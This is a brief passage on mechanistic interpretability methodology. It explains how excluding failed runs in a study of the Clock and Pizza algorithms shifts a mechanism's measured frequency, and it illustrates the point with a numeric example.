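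Excluding failed runs, as the study of the Clock and Pizza algorithms did, also changes the question from how often all runs use an alternative mechanism to how often successful runs do. If 100 suppressed runs produced 40 perfect networks, and 30 of those used an alternative, the alternative's frequency would be 75% among the successful networks but could be as low as 30% among all runs.
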